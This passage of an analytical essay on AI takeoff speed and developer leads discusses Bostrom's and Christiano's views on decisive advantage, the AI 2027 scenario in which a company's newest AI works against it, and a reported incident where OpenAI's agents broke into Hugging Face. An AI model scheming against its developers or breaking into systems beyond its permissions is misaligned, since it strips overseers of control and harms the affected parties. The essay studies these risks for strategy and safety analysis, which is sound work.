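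*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, includes an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times its original productivity, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

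Today's developers would need a smaller increase because they start out larger. By the same calculation, a company that spends $50 billion a year would need a 200-fold increase. One participant in the discussion objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone if it were good at stealing or could gain control of something narrower, such as armies. Christiano thought it more likely that a company that became economically dominant would have its own assets confiscated by force.

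Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could give one project a decisive lead, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also described an intermediate danger, in which AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the economy and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources ended up with 90% of them. Christiano considered this unlikely and thought that clearer communication could make it less likely still.

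Christiano later argued that takeoff would be gradual, because a slightly worse version usually precedes any very powerful technology. His test for a gradual takeoff is that world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. At current growth of around 3% a year, doubling takes more than 20 years. In a gradual takeoff, governments and rivals would see large economic effects well before any developer could overpower them, and would have time to react.

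Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to a takeoff, and says that a powerful state might steal, sabotage or attack one abroad. To benefit from a large eventual advantage, the leader therefore has to keep its lead through the period when rivals can see a takeoff coming and can still respond.

The obvious test case is the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been able to get one. Some prominent thinkers, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated using or threatening a first strike to keep the monopoly. The US government instead proposed international control in 1946, which Stalin rejected, and the monopoly ended in 1949. The United States did not use this lead, which was longer than any measured in AI, because the consequences would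 have been so severe.

Bostrom replies that enough technological superiority would make disarming rivals less destructive. A state that could disarm every rival without killing anyone would be much more tempted to do so than the United States was in 1946. An AI system acting for itself might also lack the caution and internal disagreements that restrain human governments. Both points depend on a gap far larger than eight months of progress at the old pace.

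### The lags in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how a lag of months could matter even before anyone dominates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027.

| Developer | Behind the leader in the scenario | Measured in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other US companies | 3 to 9 months | OpenAI or Anthropic: days to a few months |
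| | | Google, xAI, Meta in August: at least 5 to 6 months |
| China, 2026 | about 6 months | mostly 4 to 8 months |
| China, 2027, after stealing a model | about 2 months | – |

The scenario was nearly right about China. Its main mistake so far is that it gives the leader a clear margin over every American rival, even though two companies have been nearly level for most of 2026.

By autumn 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, China's two-month lag equals nearly nine years of progress at the old rate, but to OpenBrain's leaders it still seems frighteningly short. When they find evidence that their newest AI is working against them, they have to decide whether to stop and risk losing the lead. In one of the two endings, the US government gives OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals so it can slow down and stay ahead.

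The size of a developer's lead therefore also limits how long it can be careful without losing that lead. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At its usual pace, the frontier advances about half an ECI point in two weeks. At ten times that pace, it would advance more than 5 points, as much as Fable 5.2's initial lead.

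The scenario's dates are much less certain than its logic. According to a blog post by the company Apolo, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland found in February 2026 that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the speed they had assumed. After METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's effect on research was now several months ahead of the scenario. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building their own successors. A change this large within nine months is a good reason not to rely on either assessment for a date.

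### What would keep the field multipolar and what would end it

The kind of acceleration matters as much as its speed. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish acceleration driven by better software alone, by better software and chip technology, and by both of these plus the whole chain of chip production. Acceleration from software alone could happen inside one company's data centres, so they expect it to concentrate power in one company or country. Acceleration that needed new factories would involve many firms and countries, each able to bargain, sell to rivals or refuse to cooperate.

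If experiments and training runs continue to need a great deal of compute, progress will depend on the supply of chips, and one developer is less likely to pull far ahead suddenly. This protects the developers that have chips, mainly the large American companies, from being left behind. It protects Chinese developers much less, because limited access to chips is their main handicap. Several American companies could easily stay close to one another while China fell further behind.

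Competition among the leading developers helps to sustain itself. While two or three companies have similar models, none can stop selling its best one for long without losing customers, and followers can use and learn from each release. If one company got far enough ahead to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it, this pressure to sell would disappear. The gap on public benchmarks would then stay stable or even shrink while the real gap grew.

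A government could also end domestic competition directly. If the United States merged its leading projects or pooled their compute, as in *AI 2027*, the new project would have no close rival at home and a longer lead over China. Better security against theft and copying would also lengthen the lead, because it would remove one of the ways followers have kept up. Governments have good reasons to want that security anyway, since it keeps dangerous models away from criminals.

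Slowing the leader down would make a lead of months less likely to become decisive, if its rivals slowed down as well. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. An agreement that covered only the most advanced models could also leave much of the research running. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

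Even a large lead in AI wouldn't make one state dominant while its rivals could still inflict unacceptable damage. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack without having the best AI, as long as it is confident that the leader's AI can't find and disable those weapons, intercept them, or paralyse its government before it can launch them. If it lost that confidence, it might attack the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive, so the most dangerous period could come while the leader was still vulnerable.
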